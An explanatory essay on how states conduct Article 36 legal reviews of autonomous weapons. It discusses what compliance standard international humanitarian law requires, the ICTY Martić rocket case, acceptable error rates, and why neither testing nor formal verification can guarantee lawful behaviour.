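# Testing and formal verification in legal reviews of autonomous weapons

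## What a weapons review is, and the argument about testing and proof

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before its armed forces use it. Reviewers ask whether using the weapon would break international law, especially international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is harder to review because, once a person activates it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Reviewers therefore have to predict how it will behave in situations that nobody has tried. The usual way to do this is to test the weapon. Whether testing can ever be enough, and whether mathematical proof could provide what it lacks, are questions of law, statistics and computer science.

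### The duty to review

The duty comes mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, concludes from the words "some or all" that a state must not field a weapon if every use would be unlawful, but may field it if only some uses would be, provided it restricts how its forces use the weapon.

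During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to review new weapons. The proposal won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, and the treaty left reviews to each state. States tend to conduct them in secret, and Buchan notes that this has raised doubts about how rigorous the reviews are, or whether some happen at all.

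Article 36 prescribes no procedure. Buchan reads it as allowing a review by a standing committee, an ad hoc panel, a single defence official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser, though he doubts that a commander could get the technical help an AI-enabled weapon requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, however, thinks the article implies a mandatory standing procedure for all weapons, as Netta Goussac wrote in a 2019 post on its law blog. Reviewers have to understand test results, computer modelling and technical specifications well enough to draw legal conclusions from them. Engineers call the work that produces this material testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

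The Protocol binds only its parties. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties and 22 states outside, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. The United States and Israel review their weapons anyway. The US government does so as a matter of policy, and has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel said in 2016 that reviews are the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call them a customary duty. States also have a self-interested reason to review weapons, since a review can save them from buying a weapon that they later find they may not use, as Goussac pointed out.

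Another legal argument also applies to states outside the Protocol. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions commits states to respect IHL and to ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state that fields a military AI system without assessing it has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that this duty requires a review before fielding, but considers it narrower than Article 36, which also applies to the earlier stages of study and development and covers all of international law. The common Article 1 duty may be wider in one respect because, as Goussac and Liivoja observe, its wording does not end the duty at fielding. This matters for software that its makers keep updating.

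Researchers know of few states that have a review process. Nine had confirmed one to the ICRC by 2006. Goussac wrote in 2019 that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and that fewer than 20 of them were publicly known to have a formal review mechanism. Jevglevskaja counted at least 20 in research that included interviews with reviewing authorities. Buchan still gives "fewer than 20" in 2026, but takes the figure from a 2019 source, and no newer count seems to have replaced it. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a meeting in Sydney of experts from eight states, describes the practice as "far from universal". The true number could be somewhat higher, given the secrecy around reviews, and some states may rely on reviews that others have done.

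### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

Most of the debate uses a broad definition of autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense defines one as a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how such a system works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and it applies force when the readings match a target profile, a generalised pattern that represents a type of target. The person therefore knows the profile, but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

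A ship's close-in defence gun is a simple case. Its profile might be "small, very fast and heading for this ship". In open water, little fits that description except an incoming missile, and a missile is a military object regardless of its surroundings. A sailor usually watches the system and can stop it.

A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, can be far more complicated. Some existing types home in on radar signals. Suppose instead that the munition detects armoured vehicles by shape and heat. A tank produces a different image under a camouflage net or in heavy rain, and a tractor with a hot engine may produce an image similar to a tank's. An enemy can also deceive the system. Buchan mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Even a perfect match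 does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because a tank whose crew are climbing out to surrender, or one parked against the wall of a full clinic, may produce the same sensor image as a tank the munition could lawfully destroy.

Neither example needs artificial intelligence. A 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an AWS. Existing systems of this kind mostly ran on simple rules. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the standard definition also covers missile interceptors and even landmines, and they consider it too broad to be useful in debate. In 2026 an expert group meeting in Geneva agreed a definition for *lethal*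 systems, which adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find that too broad as well, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill. The breadth matters little for the question of guarantees, because guarantees are already difficult to give for a weapon triggered by its surroundings. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, adds to the difficulty.

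### Four meanings of "verification"

"Verification" means at least four different things in this field, so a phrase like "unverifiable weapon" can mislead.

- **Checking against requirements.** In engineering, to verify a system is to check that it does what its requirements state, for instance that a gun can track a missile at a given range. Validation, the companion term, is the check that those requirements suit the intended use.
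- **Mathematical proof.** Formal verification is a proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification for all inputs the model allows. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what the system must or must not do.
- **A commander's duty.** Under IHL, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An operator who studies the camera image before allowing an armed sentry post to fire is verifying a target, whatever tests the sentry post has passed.
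- **Inspection under a treaty.** In arms control, verification is how states check that other states are keeping their promises. Goussac and Liivoja note that military AI has no agreed regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. They see national reviews as the main substitute, because a state can explain how it reviews weapons without revealing the technical details of any one of them.

The argument about guarantees concerns mathematical proof and checking systems against their requirements. Armed forces have long relied on tests to verify conventional hardware, which behaves the same way under the same inputs and conditions. According to SIPRI (2026), formal methods are hard to apply to machine learning, so developers rely mainly on simulations and operational trials. These give only "a partial picture" of how a system performs and may fail.

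### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of what it will do in a particular circumstance. If a loitering munition misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand, its reliability is known, but a commander cannot tell from that rate whether it will misidentify the vehicle now coming down the road.

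Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing the process by which a system works, and in the broad sense it means knowing the outcome. A landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, since people know that pressure sets it off but not who will step on it. The ICRC holds that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because their environment triggers them. Machine learning can make them unpredictable in the narrow sense too, since even the developers may be unable to explain how the software gets from a sensor reading to an output.

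This matters to a reviewer, who has to foresee what the weapon will do in its normal or expected use. Buchan writes that if a system has an excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians, but there is no sound technical explanation for that record, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Goussac and Liivoja call many AI systems brittle, meaning that performance can fall when conditions differ from those in the training data. A failure rate measured at one test range therefore may not hold elsewhere.

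### The argument

A circumstance is everything about a situation of use that can change what the system does or whether that is lawful. It includes rain on the lens, which affects the sensor, and a crew's surrender, which may affect only what is lawful. A compliance claim is the statement that, for every circumstance c in a stated set C, what the system does in c is lawful. A guarantee would be evidence from which this claim follows with certainty.

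The argument that no such guarantee is available has seven premises:

1. Full compliance means lawful behaviour in every circumstance of use.
2. Nobody can list all of those circumstances in advance.
3. Empirical testing, meaning runs of the system or of a simulation of it in chosen situations, examines only finitely many of them.
4. A single unlawful result refutes the compliance claim.
5. No finite run of passed tests entails the compliance claim.
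6. Formal verification can cover all inputs at once, but what it establishes is that a model satisfies a specification.
7. No specification captures the whole of the law, and no model captures the whole of the battlefield.

Therefore neither testing nor proof can guarantee that an AWS complies with the law.

Suppose engineers test the vehicle-hunting munition in 5,000 different scenes and it strikes unlawfully in one. If that scene lies within the stated range of conditions, the compliance claim is false, however many other scenes the munition handles lawfully. If the munition behaves lawfully in all 5,000, the claim may be true, but the results don't rule out an unlawful strike in a scene the engineers haven't tested.

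So the engineers prove mathematically that the software never releases the warhead when the image classifier, the component that labels what the camera sees, reports a confidence below 95 percent. The proof covers every image the camera could produce, including the one in scene 5,001, which no amount of testing could do. But the theorem is only about a number inside the software. It doesn't show whether an object that the classifier labels "tank" at 97 percent is a tank, or whether its crew have surrendered. To infer the compliance claim from the theorem, the engineers would also need assurance that the mathematical model used in the proof matches the real munition and the real world in every respect that matters, and that the specification rules out everything the law forbids.

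Premise 5 depends on premise 2. If engineers could list every circumstance and test the system in each one, and if the system always did the same thing in the same circumstance, passing every test would entail the claim. Goussac argued in 2019 that nobody could test AI in a weapon's targeting functions that completely, partly because the weapon interacts with a changing environment that engineers can't simulate in advance.

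The argument also leaves open how likely an unlawful strike is. A weapon could comply perfectly for its whole service life even if no one could have guaranteed that it would. The ICRC made a different and stronger claim in 2019, when it doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL at all outside the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments. To show that a state is prohibited from fielding the weapon, the argument would need a further premise, that the law requires a guarantee of full compliance before use. How strict the legal standard is remains a separate question.

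## What standard of compliance the law asks for

Premise 1 equates full compliance with lawful behaviour in every circumstance of use. Article 36 instead requires a reviewer to determine whether use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and lawyers disagree about what the reviewer has to establish to do so. On the strictest view, the weapon must behave lawfully in every conceivable circumstance. A more moderate view requires this only in the normal or expected circumstances of use. On the most permissive view, the reviewer need only find that some lawful use exists. Each view requires different evidence, and premise 1 is false under at least one of them.

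### From every circumstance to one lawful use

According to the ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Additional Protocols, a reviewer considers a weapon's "normal or expected use", and a state "is not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses". The ICRC quotes this passage in its guide to weapons reviews. No weapon could pass a review that covered every conceivable circumstance, because a soldier can fire a rifle at a prisoner and a commander can aim a very accurate missile at a hospital. The Commentary does not bind states, but lawyers often use it to interpret the treaty.

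The ICRC applied the same standard to autonomous weapons in 2025. A reviewer who follows it starts with the plan for using the weapon. For the munition that targets armoured vehicles, the plan might be to strike tank columns in open country by day, at least ten kilometres from any town. The evidence would then have to cover the range of conditions normally found there, including dust, camouflage nets, the occasional farm vehicle and crews who abandon their tanks. The ICRC also holds that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how the system works, so test results alone would not be enough.

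The exception for misuse does not cover the enemy's actions. A commander who ignores instructions and sends the munition into a town is misusing it, but a commander is still using it as planned if the enemy heats civilian lorries to look like tanks to an infrared sensor. Armies routinely try to deceive each other's sensors, so deception is one of the expected circumstances, and the ICRC lists spoofing and other countermeasures among the things users must understand. Even a narrow plan of use therefore leaves the reviewer with an open-ended set of situations to consider, because an opponent will look for ones the engineers missed.

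The standard does not seem to require certainty. The ICRC writes that a reviewer must be "satisfied" that the system is legal. It also quotes a 2021 draft by the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which called for "sufficient confidence about its effects". Neither text gives a numerical threshold.

The most permissive reading is based on the idea of a weapon that is unlawful in itself. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the same expert group, explains that American reviews generally focus on whether a treaty or customary law prohibits the weapon's use in all circumstances. To decide whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, reviewers ask whether forces could use it "under any set of circumstances", meaning at least one, in line with distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets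 from civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The US settles most other targeting questions on the facts of a particular operation. The International Court of Justice used similar language in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it said that states must never use weapons that are "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets".

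This reading reverses what tests can prove. A claim that some lawful use exists needs only one example, so engineers could establish it by showing that the munition reliably distinguishes tanks from everything else on an empty plain. Ten thousand failures in cities would not refute it. But the example must be a type of situation in which the weapon performs dependably, rather than a single successful strike, because even a weapon that fires at random will sometimes hit a military target.

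American reviewers seem to look at more than what is merely possible. The 2017 paper adds that they should consider "in particular the intended concept of employment". The U.S. Department of Defense (2017), replying to questions from SIPRI, cites a Navy instruction that requires reviewers to ensure that a weapon's *intended use* is consistent with the law. This is close to the ICRC's standard, but the two can give different results when a force does something that it did not intend but that anyone could have expected, such as using a munition it bought for the desert in a war fought mostly in cities.

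For states bound by Article 36, showing that a weapon has one lawful use is not enough, because the ICRC reads the article as also aiming to restrict weapons that would be unlawful only in some circumstances. One lawful use shows only that the weapon is not unlawful in all circumstances. The reviewer also has to work out where lawful use ends and turn that boundary into conditions on fielding the weapon. Within those conditions, the compliance claim still applies to every circumstance. If a state approves a munition for open country by day, for example, the claim covers everything that could reasonably be expected to happen there during the day.

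### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. It separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a commander can carry out even with a lawful weapon. Reviewers mainly consider the rule on weapons, while commanders must apply the rule on attacks every time they activate a system.

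The ICRC's version of the rule on weapons requires that forces be capable of using an AWS lawfully in *all* of its normal or expected circumstances, while the US version refers to *any* set of circumstances. Suppose a munition is accurate in open country but very inaccurate in towns, and the state that owns it expects to fight in both. Under the US wording, the munition is probably not indiscriminate by nature, because it has a lawful use. Under the ICRC's wording, it may be indiscriminate by nature unless the state restricts it to open country and so changes what counts as its normal use.

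In the ICRC's view, a weapon can also fall under the prohibition because nobody understands it well enough. If a system is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the ICRC compares using it to "blind firing". It similarly doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm that uses machine learning, because people can predict the swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions.

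This goes too far if it means that knowledge of probabilities is never enough. Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and artillery as a whole is not unlawful. The ICRC's concern is more persuasive when the probabilities themselves are in doubt. Engineers may have estimated a swarm's behaviour from trials in conditions very different from those in which it will fight, and then even a precise estimate may be wrong.

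Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on when and where it takes place. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon system set to strike a certain type of troop carrier. Even if the system is lawful elsewhere, activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, or if the user did not know what else in the area might trigger it.

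### The Orkan rockets in Zagreb

An international court has already used measurements of a weapon's accuracy to judge whether its use was lawful. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb on the orders of Milan Martić, president of the self-declared Republic of Serbian Krajina. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, later tried him.

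The ICTY's trial judgment in *Prosecutor v Milan Martić* (2007) describes the Orkan as an unguided weapon. The rockets fired at Zagreb carried cluster warheads, which can hold 288 bomblets, each with 420 pellets that are lethal up to ten metres away. A rocket releases its bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they land over about two hectares.

Nobody could predict very precisely where those two hectares would be, because the error grows with distance and reaches about 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of 50 kilometres. The launch site was between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb. According to the evidence, a shot from 49 kilometres had an elliptical area of dispersion of 972 by 1,032 metres. The defence argued that the city contained military targets, including the Ministry of Defence, whose complex a witness put at 300 by 400 metres. A Serb forces report listed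 the ministry, the Presidential Palace and the airport as targets for 2 May. The judges found that only the airport had been hit, by one bomblet that landed in a parking lot.

The judges held that the presence of military targets made no difference. They found that the Orkan could not hit a chosen target, because of both the kind of weapon it is and "the firing range in this specific instance". Although they also called it "an indiscriminate weapon", the judgment makes most sense as a finding about this use of the Orkan rather than every use. The judges relied on the extreme range and the dense population, and they noted that the rocket's primary military use is against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Firing the same rocket from much closer at tanks in open country might be lawful.

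The judges combined a statistical measure of error with the range and the setting to show that the weapon could not do what the law required. They did not have to explain the path of each rocket. A reviewer of an AWS could use a munition's rate of misidentifying vehicles in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a rocket's scatter at a given range is fairly stable, while an image classifier's error rate can change sharply with the scene.

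The Martić judgment did not specify how much dispersion would have been acceptable. In another case, over the shelling of the Croatian town of Knin in August 1995, the trial judges took 200 metres as the permissible margin of error for artillery, according to the SENSE Center, an archive of the tribunal's work. In 2012 the appeals judges unanimously found that the trial judges had erred in deriving that figure, and a majority overturned the convictions. A reviewer who sets a numerical limit on an autonomous weapon's errors would likewise need to show where the number comes from.

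### "Any and all possible strikes"

The ICRC's position on commanders closely resembles premise 1. The ICRC says that those who use an AWS must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period in which the system is active. This follows from the ICRC's view that each occasion on which the system selects and engages a target is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the system. Since no person intervenes after that, people have to make all the legal assessments beforehand. If the munition could strike any of fifty vehicles over six hours, its user would have to be able to answer for a strike on each of them.

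However, the ICRC qualifies this in the next sentence, which says that users need to account for all "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike. Elsewhere in the paper, it wants a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The proportionality rule is similar, because it concerns the civilian harm a commander expects before the attack. "Possible" therefore cannot mean everything that logic or physics allows. For example, a film crew might drive a replica tank across a battlefield, but a commander with no reason to expect this would not have to plan for it.

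With that qualification, the duty is to identify every kind of thing that could foreseeably trigger a strike and to be reasonably satisfied that striking it would be lawful. This is still very demanding, and the ICRC itself thinks it possible only under strict limits on the targets, the area and the duration of use. Testing also adds to what a commander can foresee. If trials show that the munition mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, a strike on such a tractor becomes foreseeable wherever farmers are at work, even if nobody suspected the problem before.

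In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) disputes that people can make all the assessments before activation. He divides the commander's duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means picking out the particular person or object. When a commander sends out the munition to look for tanks, no particular tank has yet been picked out. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation, until the system has identified the actual target, and that nobody can discharge it in full beforehand. A proportionality judgement must also wait, because it presupposes a verified target.

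If Sari is right, the machine does part of the verification, and the review has to assess how well. A commander's careful planning could not make up for a sensor that is poor at telling tanks from tractors, since the commander will not be there when the sensor classifies a target.

### Feasible care and honest error

The duty to verify requires an attacker to do everything *feasible*, which the ICRC defines as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker can meet this standard and still hit the wrong target. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) states that civilian casualties "do not necessarily reflect a violation" of IHL. The United States' 2017 paper states more explicitly that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even if they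 kill civilians. The United States also holds that the law must judge decision-makers on the information they had at the time. When the Department of Defense announced an update to its Law of War Manual in 2023, it again referred to "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

On this view, the law governs what people do with the weapon. The United States argues that people must use a weapon in a discriminate and proportionate way, but that the weapon itself does not have to determine whether its target is a military objective, any more than a homing missile does. This complicates the compliance claim, which is that the *system's* actions are lawful. If the munition destroys a tractor, there may have been no violation, provided its users had good grounds to think that no farm vehicles were in the area and that the munition would ignore one anyway. An attack that hits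 a tank may still have been unlawful if the users sent the munition out with no idea what might trigger it.

An honest mistake is a weaker excuse when tests have already measured how often it occurs. A soldier who misreads a shape in the dark has seconds to decide, but a review can take months, and much more is feasible in that time. Suppose trials show that a munition strikes one in every thousand civilian vehicles it detects. A commander who sends it over a busy road does not intend to hit any of them, but knows roughly how many strikes to expect. It would be odd to call those strikes mere accidents. The American principle of judging people on the information available to them supports this conclusion, because that information includes the test report.

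The United States says that the law of war does not itself require rigorous testing, though it regards testing as good practice that gives commanders a reasonable expectation of a weapon's effects. If states had no duty to test and answered only for foreseeable errors, a state could reduce its responsibility by testing less. The ICRC's position would prevent this, because it treats using a weapon without sufficient knowledge of its effects as unlawful in itself.

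### How many errors a machine may make

If IHL permits some errors, it does not specify how many. The United States says only that the standard of care is "a complex question", to be answered by looking at the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession.

One candidate is human parity, which allows the machine to make mistakes as often as a competent soldier would in the same situation. This standard is intuitive, and a reviewer could test it by giving soldiers and the machine the same images. But the number of civilians a weapon will kill depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area as well as on its error rate per vehicle. Suppose the munition recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, while trained soldiers mistake one in five hundred. In an area with ten tanks and twenty civilian vehicles, the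 munition would strike 9.5 tanks on average and almost never a civilian vehicle. With ten tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would strike an average of 9.5 tanks and five civilian vehicles, so about a third of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. A commander would struggle to defend using it there, even though it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks half as often as the soldiers do.

Requiring the machine to outperform a human does not solve this problem, and it leaves open which human to compare it with. Under the rules on precautions, the relevant comparison is probably with the alternatives available to the commander. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use another weapon if it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. A munition that outperforms the average gunner could then be the wrong choice where a supervised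 version is available. The United States expects autonomy to make attacks more precise, but denies that states must use "smart" weapons whenever they have them. On either account, the comparison helps a commander choose between weapons but does not settle whether one of them is lawful.

A third possibility is that the acceptable error rate varies with the rule. An error rate is hardly relevant to some rules. A reviewer can tell from a weapon's design whether it is meant to cause permanent blindness, and if it is, good results in other respects do not make it lawful. Other rules protect small groups, and an average can hide failures to protect them. Suppose one in a hundred of the people a system encounters is trying to surrender, and the system recognises none of them. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 1 percent. The ICRC warns that using such a system at scale could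 violate the prohibition on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Proportionality allows some expected civilian harm, provided it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. This applies only to harm that is incidental to an attack on a military target, so whether it covers mistaken strikes depends partly on what counts as one attack. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, a strike on a tractor is an attack on a civilian object, not harm incidental to a strike on a tank five kilometres away. If the whole mission is one attack, mistaken strikes might count as incidental harm. A commander could then accept more of them when hunting missile launchers that are about to fire than when hunting supply trucks. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge on what counts as one attack, so lawyers have not settled what the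 error rate should measure.

A threshold that varies with the rule fits the law best, but it means reviewers have no single pass mark. They would need separate results for each group or type of object that the rules protect, and an estimate of how common each will be where the weapon is used.

### The comparison with soldiers

Armies train recruits, test them on a range and in exercises, and send them into battle knowing that some will panic, misidentify people or fire in anger. No one demands a guarantee that a particular soldier will always act lawfully. It can therefore seem inconsistent to demand one from a machine, especially if the machine makes fewer mistakes. If a state rejected the machine for lack of a guarantee and sent less accurate soldiers instead, more civilians might die.

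This is a good objection to requiring certainty, but a less convincing argument for testing machines only as much as soldiers, because copies of the same software share the same faults. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain situation and all of them face it, about ten will get it wrong, and very rarely more than twenty. If 1,000 munitions running identical software face it instead, and there is a 1 percent chance that the software has a fault that makes it fail in that situation, the expected number of failures is also ten. But there is a 99 percent chance that none will fail and a 1 percent chance that all will. An enemy who discovers the fault could also set up the same situation repeatedly.

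Soldiers share faults too, when they have had the same poor training or received the same false intelligence. Munitions from one production line carry different sensors, in different states of repair, that record slightly different scenes, so a software fault may not affect them all. A shared fault is also easier to correct, since engineers can change the software on every munition at once, though the ICRC says that a change affecting how the system selects or engages targets calls for a new review. Shared faults do justify testing the common software more than an army would test any one soldier, and looking for situations in which it fails every time as well as counting how often it fails.

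### Which readings make the premise true

Premise 1, as worded, is true only if a review must cover every conceivable circumstance, a requirement the 1987 Commentary rejects. If one lawful use is enough, the premise is false.

Under the standard of normal or expected use, a modified version of the claim is true. "Every circumstance" then means every circumstance people could reasonably expect within the conditions on which the state approves the weapon, including what an enemy is likely to try. "Lawful" means that those who field and activate the weapon have taken feasible care and have good grounds to expect that its strikes will comply. This is the best account of what Article 36 requires of the states it binds, and the practice the United States describes is close to it. Reviewers must still make a judgement about untried situations, but they can base it on strong evidence short of a guarantee.

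The change also affects premise 4, which holds that a single unlawful result refutes the compliance claim. If a munition hits a tractor in a trial, reviewers cannot tell from that error alone that using the munition would be unlawful. They also need to know how often the error happens, whether anyone could have prevented it, and how many tractors there will be where the munition will be used.

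## What passed and failed tests prove

Reviewers have to draw a conclusion about untested situations from a finite list of test results. Premises 2 to 5 concern that step. They hold that nobody can list every circumstance (2), that tests examine only finitely many (3), that one unlawful result refutes the compliance claim (4), and that no number of passed tests entails it (5). Premise 3 is beyond dispute. The other three have exceptions, and how much testing can settle depends on those exceptions.

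### Finite, infinite and open sets of circumstances

Suppose engineers decide that 20 factors affect what the vehicle-hunting munition does, including rain, dust, time of day and angle of view. If they divide each factor into five levels, with rain ranging from none to a downpour, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years.

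More computers would help, up to a point. Running a million simulations at a time would finish the testing in about three years. But if the engineers thought of ten more factors with five levels each, the number of combinations would grow almost ten-million-fold, and the same setup would take about 30 million years.

Even a small component can have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a computer circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform hardly any of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they did not know in advance which ones they would ask for. A munition will likewise encounter only a tiny fraction of the scenes it could encounter,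 and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Many factors vary continuously, so the set of circumstances is infinite, and the five levels are the engineers' simplification. But a digital camera records a fixed number of pixels at a fixed number of brightness levels, so the software can receive only finitely many different images in a single frame, though far too many to test. Engineers can also manage continuous factors where behaviour changes gradually. If a gun hits its target at 2.0 and 2.1 kilometres, they have good physical reasons to expect it to hit at 2.05.

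The harder case is an open set, in which people do not know all the relevant factors. With 20 known factors of five levels each, engineers can calculate what fraction of the combinations they have tested, but they cannot do this if there may be a twenty-first factor that nobody has thought of. More computing power does not help, because a simulation varies only what its makers programmed it to vary.

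The set of circumstances is open in war partly because an opponent can add to it, and so can the response to what the opponent does. Suppose an army learns that the munition recognises tanks by their outline, and starts to cover its tanks with the plastic sheeting that local farmers use for hay. The munition's makers collect images of sheeted tanks and retrain the software. Sheeted hay trailers, which were never a problem before, might now trigger a strike.

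A target's legal status can also change while its sensor image stays the same, for instance when soldiers load a farmer's lorry with ammunition and later return it empty. Even testing a weapon on every possible image would therefore not test it in every circumstance.

Some settings are more open than others. A ship's defence gun in empty water faces far fewer unknown factors than a munition over farmland. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told a meeting in Geneva that autonomy works only within a technology's "design space", the context its designers intended, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it (Digital Watch, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, 2018). He thought autonomous weapons could never be perfectly predictable, but still wanted extensive testing. Premise 2 is therefore true of most land warfare, but weaker where a state can keep the setting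 simple.

### One counterexample and any number of passes

A claim of compliance means that the system acts lawfully in every circumstance the claim covers. One circumstance in which it acts unlawfully disproves the claim, but lawful behavior in 5,000 circumstances proves it only if the claim covers no others.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry in "A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems", the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Seeing any number of white swans does not justify concluding that all swans are white, but one black swan proves that some are not. The inference from the black swan is an ordinary deduction, because if a theory implies a certain observation and that observation does not occur, the theory is false.

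Popper went further than the asymmetry requires. He denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable, and said only that a theory that survives "detailed and severe tests" has been corroborated. Statisticians do have methods for drawing conclusions about failure rates from passed tests, but Popper's emphasis on severity is still useful to a reviewer. Tests against tanks parked side-on in clear desert light are unlikely to expose a fault. Five thousand passes in those conditions are much weaker evidence than five thousand in scenes chosen by people trying to make the munition fail, although neither set proves the claim.

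Dijkstra applied the same asymmetry to software when he wrote that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the original notes, this is a corollary of his argument that engineers cannot show that the multiplier is correct as long as they treat it as a black box, feeding in numbers and checking what comes out. He concluded that engineers have to use what they know of a mechanism's internal structure. His remark was an argument for building programs that people can reason about, and it leaves room for tests that are part of such reasoning.

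### What a failed test refutes

Under Premise 4, one unlawful strike is enough to refute "for all c in C, L(c)", but somebody first has to establish that the strike was unlawful. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether the outcome of a test was right. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that some programs have no oracle, or no practical one.

For some questions about the munition, it is easy to provide an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a test result is correct. If engineers park a tractor on the range and the munition hits it, they know it was a tractor because they put it there. Other questions need a legal judgement, such as whether the crew member who raised one arm was surrendering or waving to someone, or whether the expected harm to the people in the clinic would have been excessive. Experienced lawyers could watch the same recording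 and disagree, in which case the munition has neither clearly passed nor clearly failed.

An oracle can also be wrong. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which a tester believes a faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, in which a tester believes a sound one has failed. Suppose the assessors who act as the oracle for the munition's 5,000 test scenes wrongly mark one lawful result in a thousand as unlawful. A munition that behaved perfectly would then appear to have failed about five times. If the assessors also overlook one unlawful strike in ten, and a munition strikes unlawfully 20 times, they would record about two of those strikes as passes.

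Engineers can avoid part of the problem by changing a scene in a way that should not change the answer. If the munition's software labels a photograph "tank", it should still do so after they add light fog, and they need no new expert judgement to know this. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests of this kind, called metamorphic tests, for image and language classifiers. The method is well suited to checking whether software recognises an object, but less suited to checking legality, because some small changes to a picture, such as adding a white flag that takes up few pixels, ought to change the result.

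A failure may also come from the test itself. In a simulation, the program that draws the scene might give a tractor's engine the heat signature of a tank's, so that the munition's software responds correctly to a false picture. On a real range, a technician might have mislabelled a target. A failed test therefore shows only that the munition does not comply or that the simulator, the instruments or the records were inaccurate. For this reason, *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how thoroughly simulated tests of self-driving cars cover the possible scenarios, records whether each run's outcome is "admissible as test evidence".

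Developers who dislike a simulated test result can always blame the simulator. Popper conceded a similar problem in science, where it is logically possible to save any theory from refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition. He answered that scientific method should rule out such moves. Weapons testers could similarly set the grounds for discarding a run before they see its result, and repeat failed simulations with real vehicles.

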